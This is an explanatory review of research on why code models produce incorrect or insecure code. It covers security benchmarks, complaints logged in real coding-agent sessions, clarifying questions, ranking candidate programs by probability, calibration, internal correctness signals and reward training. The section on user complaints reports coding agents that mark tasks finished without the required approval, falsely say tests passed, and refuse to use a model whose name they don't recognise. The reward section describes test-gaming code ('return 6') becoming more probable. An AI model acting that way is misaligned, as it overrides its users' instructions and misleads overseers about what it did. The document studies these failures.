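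The models' results varied widely with the kind of protection a task needed. On average, their code was working and secure in 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, where the program must check, for example, that it doesn't read past the end of an array. The figure was 2.4% for tasks in which the program had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and 0.7% for those in which it had to withhold certain data. Careful programmers habitually write bounds checks, so these checks are part of typical good code. Which data to withhold depends on who will use the program, and that information may be missing from both the code and the request. The prime factors and the even sums in DevIntent differ in the same way.

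Models can also introduce flaws by reproducing code from memory. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code, including its vulnerability. When models had to rebuild a larger part of the project, they completed fewer tasks, but their share of working and secure solutions stayed level or increased. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model filling a gap in existing code tends to write what was there before, whereas a model rebuilding a whole module designs its own checks.

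They then added one sentence telling four of the models to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table gives percentages of all 450 tasks.

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 91.8 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
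| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Three models improved by 15 to 21 points with the reminder, so they could write secure code for many tasks where they hadn't done so without it. Almost every user would want the secure version, so this is fairly clear evidence of intent misalignment. The remaining failures are harder to classify. The reminder hardly helped with withheld data or forbidden addresses, where the model would also need to know the policy.

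Zhao and colleagues had less success with similar advice. Their standard prompt already contained a general reminder about security. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid only raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking the agent to identify the risks itself raised that share to 14.5%, but reduced the share of working solutions from 57.0% to 50.0%. Newer models may make better use of a reminder, but this comparison can't confirm that because the two sets of tasks also differ.

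A choice of library version can be insecure too. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, analysed 117,062 changes that people and coding agents made to the external packages their projects use. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. The paper's measure of net security impact was −98 for agents and +1,316 for people. These are totals, so they depend on how many changes each group made and what the changes were for. Agents may choose vulnerable versions because models reproduce version numbers that were common in their training data, much as they do with deprecated library calls.

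### What users complain about

Benchmarks with hidden requirements can't measure how often gaps in requests cause trouble in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such trouble in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted an episode of misalignment when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 found 16,118 episodes and gave each one or more labels, and human experts checked samples of its work.

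In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those cases the request was incomplete or ambiguous. For example, one developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that keeps loading more items as the user scrolls. We would expect this kind of failure under the prediction view if the agent's reading is the more common one, but the study didn't check whether it is.

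More often, in 38.33% of episodes, agents broke a rule the developer had stated. Some kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, and others marked tasks as finished without waiting for the required approval. In another 22.58%, the agent misreported its own work, such as by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't.

Tang and colleagues attributed only 2.44% of all episodes to a default that overrode an explicit instruction. For example, an agent might add checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal, or refuse to use a new model because it didn't recognize the name. One might expect a much larger share if agents failed mainly by doing what is usual.

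The 2.44% by definition covers only cases in which the developer had given an instruction, so it doesn't measure how often agents fill gaps with defaults. When the developer had said nothing and the agent chose the usual option, the cause would normally be an underspecified request, which accounts for 15.36% of episodes.

Even for broken instructions, the share that involved a default is uncertain. In 26.85% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the log. Another 36.49% went into a residual category for agents that had clearly received an instruction and failed to follow it, which doesn't explain why they failed. One agent had to make a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and produced a complete migration procedure instead. Tang and colleagues cite this as a broken constraint, but a full migration is also the standard way to make such a change. The true share could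 be anywhere from about 2.44%, if no episodes in these two categories involved a default, to around two thirds, if all of them did.

The labels are also too unreliable to support such a small number. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on the cause in 72% of the 100 episodes they checked. A sample of that size would contain only two or three cases of a default overriding an instruction, too few to estimate how many such cases GPT-5.4 missed or wrongly included.

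Some results count against the prediction view as a full account of what goes wrong. An instruction is part of the context, and a good predictor should take it into account. The view can explain why an agent breaks a rule that demands something unusual, as when two built-in functions swap names. It explains less well why an agent ignores a simple request to wait for approval. A false report of success is a different kind of failure from writing code the user didn't intend. To test the view on instructions that agents disobey, researchers could ask programmers what they would normally have done in each situation, without showing them the instruction, and count how often the agent did the same.

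Complaints in sessions like these probably understate how often agents fill gaps with something the user wouldn't have chosen, because users don't notice every such choice. A developer who gets a working but insecure password check, or who gets pandas without knowing that Polars exists, sees no reason to complain.

### Asking instead of guessing

An agent can ask for missing information, and it should when asking takes less of the user's time than guessing wastes on average. Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute, and a wrong guess wastes 30. If the most common reading of the request is wrong 10% of the time, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so asking is better. If that reading is wrong only 1% of the time, guessing wastes 18 seconds on average, so guessing is better.

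*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking questions helps coding agents when a request is incomplete. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten 500 real problem reports from Python projects, which human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. Agents then tried to fix each problem given the full report, only the short version, or the short version and a chance to ask questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full report and could also tell the agent which files needed changing.

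When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, all of them solved significantly more problems than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku reached up to 80% of theirs. Two weaker open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%. Real users might help less than the simulated user did, since they can be impatient or unsure of what they want.

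The models almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to. Under the prediction view, we would expect this of a base model, but these models had all been post-trained. They may have learned in post-training that finishing a task gets more reward than interrupting it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell when a question was needed. They gave the agents a mix of full and shortened reports and told them either that they could ask if anything was unclear (mild) or that asking was critical to success (strong). The table gives the percentage of shortened reports on which the agent failed to ask and the percentage of full reports on which it asked unnecessarily.

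| Model | Failed to ask, mild | Asked unnecessarily, mild | Failed to ask, strong | Asked unnecessarily, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. When the models had to ask questions, the two Claude Sonnet models searched the project first and asked about what they couldn't find. They asked about four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some whose answers were in the code.

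Coding agents still seldom asked for clarification in 2026. *AM-Bench* (2026) found average clarification rates of 8.5% to 10.7% in most of the agent programs it tested, and 26.6% in one. It estimates that answers to clarifying questions would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was incomplete, but would do little to prevent agents from violating constraints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups on incomplete instructions for managing servers and other infrastructure. When it wasn't clear which system an instruction referred to, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behavior, although asking should be more worthwhile when the stakes are higher.

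Training can make models more likely to ask for clarification. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to do this asked on 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases. The tasks were general ones for assistants, not only programming. The result suggests that models' tendency not to ask comes from what developers have trained them to do, and is not an inevitable consequence of next-token prediction.

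*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. Models often guessed requirements that the prompt didn't mention, but not consistently, and after an update they were more likely to stop meeting these than the ones the prompt stated. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following the long instructions. It is therefore more useful to state only the requirements a model would otherwise get wrong, but the user has to know which those are.

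### Tests that the user confirms

A test can reveal a gap in a request that the user hadn't noticed. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that uses tests this way. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request. The system runs every program on every test, then shows the user a test on which the programs disagree and asks whether the test's result is right. It discards the programs that contradict the answer and repeats with another test.

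*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for the shared elements of two lists. If a value appears twice in both lists, it isn't clear whether the result should contain it once or twice. A user can settle this by rejecting a test whose expected result contains the duplicate, even if they hadn't thought of the question before seeing the test.

To choose the next test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and fail each candidate, then divides the smaller count by the larger. A test that splits ten programs five to five scores 1, the maximum, because either answer eliminates half of them. This saves the user time, but tests for unusual behavior score low. If nine of the ten programs keep the first copy of each duplicate record and one keeps the last, the test that separates them scores only 0.11, and TiCoder may never show it to the user. If all ten keep the first copy, the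 test scores zero, and a user who wants the last copy needs a new set of programs, written with the confirmed test in the context. DevIntent suggests that this could happen often, since all of a model's passing solutions broke a hidden constraint on about half of the problems.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers. Each had to decide which of five generated programs, if any, did what a short description asked. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When they first answered yes or no to two generated tests, they were right 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they instead saw only the input and had to type the correct output, they were right 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without any tests.

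The difference may arise because people find it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. They had apparently looked for the first gap between the numbers in the list, which is natural if one forgets that the count starts from 0. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

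In larger experiments, the researchers replaced the users with reference solutions, which always gave the right answer. Within five questions, pass@1 on two sets of short Python problems rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. An earlier version of the system, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent. It failed to find one within ten questions for 4% to 13% of the problems.

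Asking users to confirm tests works best for short functions with clear inputs and outputs. For the password check, a yes-or-no question would have to compare response times, and someone would first have to realise that those times matter. The tests may miss the same requirements as the code, especially if the same model writes both.

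## Is the code a model finds most probable also the most likely to be correct?

TiCoder needs a user who can confirm or reject its tests. Without one, the way to choose between candidate programs that takes the least extra computation is to compare the probabilities the model gives them. Next-token training rewards a match with existing text, whether or not that text works. Probability might still indicate correctness, because programmers fix many of their bugs, so the right line should usually be more common in public code than any particular wrong one.

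### Buggy lines are harder to predict

In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues tested whether a language model assigns low probability to buggy code. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and labeled a line as buggy if a fix deleted it. They then measured each line's average surprisal per token, using an n-gram model that also tracked repetition within the file.

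In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines had an average entropy 1.67 to 1.80 bits per token higher than other lines, which makes each token about a third as probable. The replacement lines were 1.52 to 1.62 bits per token lower than the buggy ones. Both differences shrank when the researchers included larger fixes, possibly because a large fix also deletes lines that weren't wrong.

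In one project, a buggy line called the method `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. Correcting it lowered the line's surprisal from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. But a bug can also be more predictable than its fix. One developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line matched existing code, so the fix raised its surprisal by 5.75 bits.

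Surprisal alone was a weak bug detector. Only about one in 660 of the lines compared was buggy, so most surprising lines had no bug. Ray and colleagues ranked the lines by surprisal and looked at the top 5%. By their measure, this ranking was only 17% better than a random order, but it was more than twice as good as random when they also accounted for each line's statement type.

People made these mistakes, not the model that scored them. A code model's own mistakes are harder to detect by scoring, because the model will assign most of them a high probability too.

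### Picking one program out of a hundred

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Codex on correct standalone functions. With a single attempt per problem, it solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. When they drew 100 samples per problem and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to choose among the samples, it solved 77.5%.

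Comparison with the single-attempt figure understates how much ranking helped, because the 100 samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8, at which a single sample from this model solved only 32.2% of problems. Choosing by probability therefore raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points over choosing at random, while a perfect choice would have raised it by 45.

The result also depends on using the average log-probability per token. The most probable program is the one with the highest total log-probability, and choosing by the total could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Every extra token lowers the total, so this method favours short programs. A program of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.107. A program of 30 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total of only 0.042, although each of its tokens is more predictable.

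Ranking programs by probability doesn't always bring even this limited benefit. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022) reports that for a very small model, GPT-Neo 125M, choosing by probability lowered pass@1 from 1.4% to 1.0%, even though the chosen programs ran without errors slightly more often (43.6% against 41.1%). Choosing with a separate model trained to recognise faulty programs raised pass@1 to 6.5%.

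Agreement between samples can be a better guide to correctness than probability. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023), choosing the program that shared the most words with the other samples solved 61.5% of HumanEval problems with one Codex model, while choosing the program with the highest average log-probability solved 60.4%. For Llama-13B, the figures were 24.2% and 22.1%.

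### How far to trust a confident model

Someone who has only one program needs to know whether to trust it. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right: of all the programs with a confidence of 70%, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the programs into groups with similar confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

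error = Σ (programs in group / all programs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model completes 100 lines. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those (70%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 12 of those (30%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.20. If we replace 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.3, the error falls to zero.

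A low error doesn't make a score useful. In this example, 54% of all lines are correct, so a score of 0.54 for every line would also have an error of zero, but it wouldn't help decide which lines to check. The skill score, 1 − B/B₀, corrects for this. B is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and B₀ is the same quantity for the constant score, which therefore has a skill of zero. In the example, the original scores have a skill of about −0.01, and the rescaled ones have 0.15.

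*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration for Codex, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen2. Calibration errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 for scores taken directly from the models' probabilities. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for two of these scores, the average probability of its tokens and the probability of the whole output. Skill is measured after rescaling.

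| Task | Passed tests | Error, average | Error, whole output | Skill, average | Skill, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a line in a real Python project | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval functions | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| MBPP functions (short Python problems) | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Repairing one-line Defects4J bugs | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

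The average token probability greatly overstated how likely line completions and repairs were to be correct. In one case, GPT-3.5 incorrectly completed a method that clears a list of jobs, with an average token probability of 91%. Of the completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Spiess and colleagues also found correct code with very low model confidence.

On functions, the probability of the whole output had the opposite problem. Its error on MBPP is 0.71, almost as large as the pass rate of 72%. We would expect this if the model gave nearly every program, including the correct ones, a probability close to zero.

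These failures fit the prediction view well. Codex's probabilities were well calibrated for whether its next token matched the one in the file. For whole lines, the unscaled scores were well calibrated only if "correct" meant identical to the original line, and about half of the GPT-3.5 lines that passed the tests differed from the original. Training had made the probabilities fairly good estimates of what people had written, but they were poor estimates of whether the code worked.

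Some skill remained after rescaling. For comparison, the German weather service requires a skill of at least 0.05 for a good forecast. But rescaling needs dozens of programs already checked for correctness, and it may not carry over to other tasks. When Spiess and colleagues applied the rescaling for line completion to functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Rescaling also can't improve the choice among candidates if it leaves their order unchanged.

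Asking the model for its confidence didn't reliably help either. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an error of 0.42 on line completion, but its judgements reached a skill score of 0.15 when it was shown worked examples similar to the line it was judging. All three models are several years old. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) still says confidence and correctness are often misaligned, but bases this on earlier studies.

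### The most probable program and the most probable behavior

A correct program can have a low probability because the model splits probability among the many ways to write it. Suppose a model gives one wrong program a probability of 0.20 and each of ten correct programs a probability of 0.06. The ten differ in variable names and loops but always return the same results. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other wrong programs. The most probable program is wrong, even though the correct behavior has the highest total probability, 0.60.

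Suppose a model gives one wrong program a probability of 20% and ten correct programs 6% each. A random sample is then correct 60% of the time, while always choosing the most probable program is never correct. Lowering the temperature reduces the chance of a correct program. If a single token decides between all these programs, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the wrong program has a weight of 0.040 and the ten correct ones have a combined weight of only 0.036. This could produce the pattern Orly and colleagues found on some problems, where the chance of success was zero at temperature zero and rose as the temperature increased.

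The remedy is to add up the probabilities of programs that do the same thing. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, did this in four steps:

1. Models write 100 programs for the same request.
2. A model writes test inputs, without saying what the right outputs are.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups those whose outputs are all identical.
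4. It returns a program from the largest group, or no program at all if that group is too small.

In the invented example, the correct group would contain about 60 of the 100 programs, and the largest wrong group about 20. The share of programs in the largest group also serves as a confidence score.

The test used 219 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Half of the samples came from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. A random sample was correct 34.0% of the time, and a program from the largest group was correct 49.3% of the time. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 66.7% of the problems, so choosing from the largest group achieved almost half of the possible improvement over a random sample.

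The score was also useful for deciding when not to answer. For GPT-4.1, the researchers set the minimum group size so that the method returned correct programs for 66.5% of the problems, the same as a single attempt. It returned wrong programs for 9.5%, compared with 33.5% for a single attempt. The researchers chose such thresholds after seeing the results on the same problems, so the error rate on new problems may be higher.

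Grouping works if correct programs agree and wrong ones fail in different ways, but it fails if most of the samples share a mistake. On HumanEval, four wrong programs came from groups large enough to pass the threshold. In each case the model had misunderstood the request, and adding one clarifying sentence fixed the problem. DevIntent suggests that samples often share a mistake when the request leaves something out. A large group of identical programs then shows that many samples follow the same reading of the request, but that reading may not be the user's.

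Ravuri and Amarasinghe claim that the remaining confident errors come only from misread requests, but their LiveCodeBench results don't fully support this. After they excluded problems where the models overlooked a stated constraint, they could answer 54 problems without an error. When they also excluded problems where the models chose an invalid algorithm, the number rose to 78. The models must therefore have agreed more strongly on some invalid algorithms than on many correct solutions.

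The method also depends on the test inputs. If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs miss the difference 37% of the time. The method doesn't account for speed either. In 52 of the 112 problems that the researchers classified as failures, the approach was valid but too slow. When a request allows several right answers, correct programs can end up in different groups.

Other researchers group programs and measure their disagreement in different ways. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) compares programs with symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for whole classes of inputs at once. The method then computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of group j, and gives no answer if the entropy is too high. If the remaining 0.20 of probability in the invented case is split among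 four programs that all behave differently, with 0.05 each, the entropy is 1.23 over behaviors but 2.61 over program texts (using natural logarithms). A method based only on the text would therefore greatly overstate the model's uncertainty about what the program should do.

Entropy treats any difference in behavior as a full disagreement, even if two programs differ on only one input in a hundred. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) proposes weighting disagreements by their size. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether programs are equivalent when running them is impractical.

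### How well does the code predict the request?

A wrong program that people often write can outrank a correct one because it is common, even if it fits the request badly. One way to reduce this advantage is to reverse the question and ask how probable the request is, given the code. A method known as Coder-Reviewer combines both directions. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) gives its score as

α × log P(request | code) / (length of request) + (1 − α) × log P(code | request) / (length of code)

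where α sets the weight of each part.

This might help because, by Bayes' rule, P(code | request) is already proportional to P(request | code) × P(code), so multiplying by P(request | code) again counts the code's fit to the request twice and its frequency once. In the rounding example above, this would raise the probability of the correct but rarer `math.floor(x + 0.5)` from 34% to 84%, if we ignore the lengths.

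Choosing the program that makes the request most predictable helps if the model gives too little weight to how well the code fits the request, but it can also favor incorrect code. A program whose comments and variable names repeat the words of the request makes the request very predictable, whatever the program does. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write descriptions from code, then chose the sample that made the original description most probable. This was better than choosing at random but worse than choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability.

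*Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) extends the idea by having the model write a new request for each candidate program, then calculating how probable each candidate is under the new requests as well as the original. This can reveal a program that fits many different requests equally well.

### Signals inside the model

At every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, before the model computes its output probabilities. These hidden states may contain information about correctness that the probabilities don't reflect.

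In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and recorded the hidden state at each program's last token. They took the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and calculated the direction along which these differences varied most. They could then score any new program by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

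One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to the correct one, but the correct program ranked first on the internal score.

In the main test, each model had to pick the benchmark's reference solution from four programs. The other three were failed attempts by other language models. In a second test, it had to pick a correct program from ten of its own. The table gives the percentage of successful choices. The direction was calculated from other tasks in the same benchmark. BigCodeBench tasks call external libraries, and the researchers used only the tasks that three larger models had all failed.

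| Benchmark | Model | Reference: probability | Reference: internal score | Own programs: random | Own programs: probability | Own programs: internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 51.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.0 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 4.8 | 50.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 56.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
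| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 36.8 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 21.3 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 44.0 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |

The internal score was much better than probability at finding the reference solution. But on BigCodeBench, selecting by probability found it only about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models must have systematically given the failed attempts higher probability, probably because other language models had written them in a style familiar to the models. The internal score may have learned the same difference in style, since the right answer was always the reference solution.

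When a model ranked its own programs, this difference in style and most of the advantage disappeared. On BigCodeBench, the internal score did worse than random choice for all four models. On HumanEval, it did better than probability for two models and worse for the other two. Directions calculated from other data sometimes did better, reaching 80.2% for OpenCoder on HumanEval, but few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

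Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, varied how they calculated the direction and found no single configuration was best. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response worked better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token worked better on HumanEval. To rule out differences in style, they also made incorrect programs by changing one detail of a correct one, such as turning a plus into a minus. On BigCodeBench, a direction calculated from these pairs distinguished new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but this didn't carry over to picking the reference from the original four programs. Either the original signal depended partly on something other than the bug, or these small edits differ too much from the mistakes models make.

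*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) avoids the problem of style by looking at the model's hidden state before it has written anything. The study used 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A simple classifier used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would be correct. Given one task the model solved and one it failed, the classifier scored the solved one higher 88% of the time. After removing the linear effect of prompt length, the figure was 84%, compared with 66% for prompt length alone.

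This is better evidence that a model's internal state contains information about whether its code will be correct, but that information may be about how hard the task is. It doesn't help in choosing between programs for the same task, because the hidden state before the first token is the same for all of them. A user could use it to decide which tasks need more checking.

None of these studies shows that a model writes wrong code despite having usable information that the code is wrong. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a separate classifier may be able to extract information from a hidden state that the rest of the model's computation can't use. To test whether the model can use it, researchers could shift the hidden states along the "correct" direction while the model writes, and check whether more of its programs pass. If they did, the model would meet Chen's first condition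 for misalignment on those tasks, because changing its hidden states would have drawn out an ability it already had.

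## Are models trained on feedback and tests still predictors of typical code?

Most models that programmers use today have gone through post-training, so the simplest version of the prediction view describes only the first stage of their training. Developers often combine several kinds of post-training, but only training on chosen examples keeps the original objective of predicting the next token.

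### What each kind of post-training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the same loss and change only the training text, from public code to a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. The model's probabilities then move towards the frequencies in that set. If 80% of public files compute a mean with `sum`, but every chosen example uses `statistics`, shifting probability to `statistics` lowers the loss. The model still predicts typical code, but code typical of the chosen examples rather than of public files.

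The examples can come from people, from a stronger model or from the model itself. When they come from the model itself, it writes many programs for each problem, and developers discard those that fail tests and train the model on the rest. If 2% of its programs pass, a model that imitated the passing programs perfectly would write only those programs, in the same proportions to each other as before. *CWM* (2025) describes a code model whose developers generated some of its examples this way over three rounds, using versions of the model already trained with rewards.

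*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual way to train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes code more probable if raters like it, and whether the code works matters only as far as they notice. If raters prefer code with comments, for example, comments become more common in both correct and incorrect programs. Raters also agreed in only 68% and 72% of comparisons in two earlier studies that the paper cites, though those studies tested language models on prose, not code.

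Tests can replace the raters. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A common method called GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in eight passes, it scores 2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. Training raises the probability of the tokens in programs with positive scores and lowers it for tokens in programs with negative scores.

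This kind of training doesn't show the model correct programs, so the model has to write one before it can learn from it. If every program in the group fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When 2% of the model's programs are correct, all eight programs in a group of eight fail 85% of the time. Some developers therefore give partial credit. In *CWM*, when a change to a software project fails the tests, it earns a reward for its similarity to a reference solution, so the training again includes some imitation.

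### How a reward reweights programs

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the programs that the trained model writes. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

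new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(new model, target), where the target is the right-hand side of the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is highest, at zero, only when the new model equals the target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act in several steps.

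Suppose a model writes correct code for a problem 2% of the time, correct code earns a reward of 1, wrong code earns 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of correct code by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, and leaves that of wrong code unchanged:

0.02 × 148.4 / (0.02 × 148.4 + 0.98) = 2.97 / 3.95 = 0.75

Correct code goes from 2% to about 75%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability and on the penalty:

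| Correct code before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5% | 97.4% | 99.98% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.02% | 0.05% | 2.9% | 81.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reward training can therefore make rare correct code common, which is one way the prediction view allows for unusual code. But every program that passes gets the same reward. Suppose the 2% probability of passing programs is split between a familiar solution at 1.9% and an unusual one at 0.1%. After training with β = 0.2, their probabilities are 71.4% and 3.8%, so the familiar one is still 19 times as probable. In this idealisation, the trained model is most likely to write whatever was typical among the programs that pass.

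Code with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however large the reward. Real networks give every token some probability, but in practice training can reward a program only if the model writes it during training. A program with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 62,500 groups of sixteen samples.

Training raises the probability of wrong code that passes the tests by the same factor as that of correct code. For the area function whose only test accepts `return 6`, suppose the model writes a correct function 2% of the time and `return 6` 1% of the time. Training with β = 0.2 raises the correct function to 55% and `return 6` to 27%. If the test is wrong, so that correct code fails it and only a program written to satisfy the test can pass, such a program goes from 1% to 60% and the correct function falls from 2% to 0.8%.

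The formula describes the best model under the objective, but training may not reach it. Without a penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the programs with the highest reward, and the objective doesn't determine how that probability is divided among them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed other recent work and left the penalty out of most of their training runs on maths problems. After 450 steps, their model still solved only 42.5% of its training problems at the first attempt. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, the model solved about as many problems in one attempt as it did without the penalty, but far fewer in 128 attempts, although a penalty should preserve variety. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping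 the training early.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Training models with rewards for passing tests usually raises the share of problems they solve in one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after this training, and counted a problem as within a model's ability if any attempt succeeded.

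For code, Yue and colleagues tested Coder-R1, trained on 12,000 programming problems, and the larger DeepCoder-14B. Both had started from models that had already been through some post-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of test rewards and does not cover base models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues list the problems that Coder-R1 and its starting model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23, and Coder-R1 solved 19 of those plus one other.

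The same thing happened gradually in one of their maths experiments. Over 450 training steps, success at the first attempt on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. For two maths problems, they also measured the probability per token that the starting model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about the same as for the most predictable of the starting model's own answers. Two problems are very few, but this is what we would expect from the formula if training mainly selects among things the model already tended to write.

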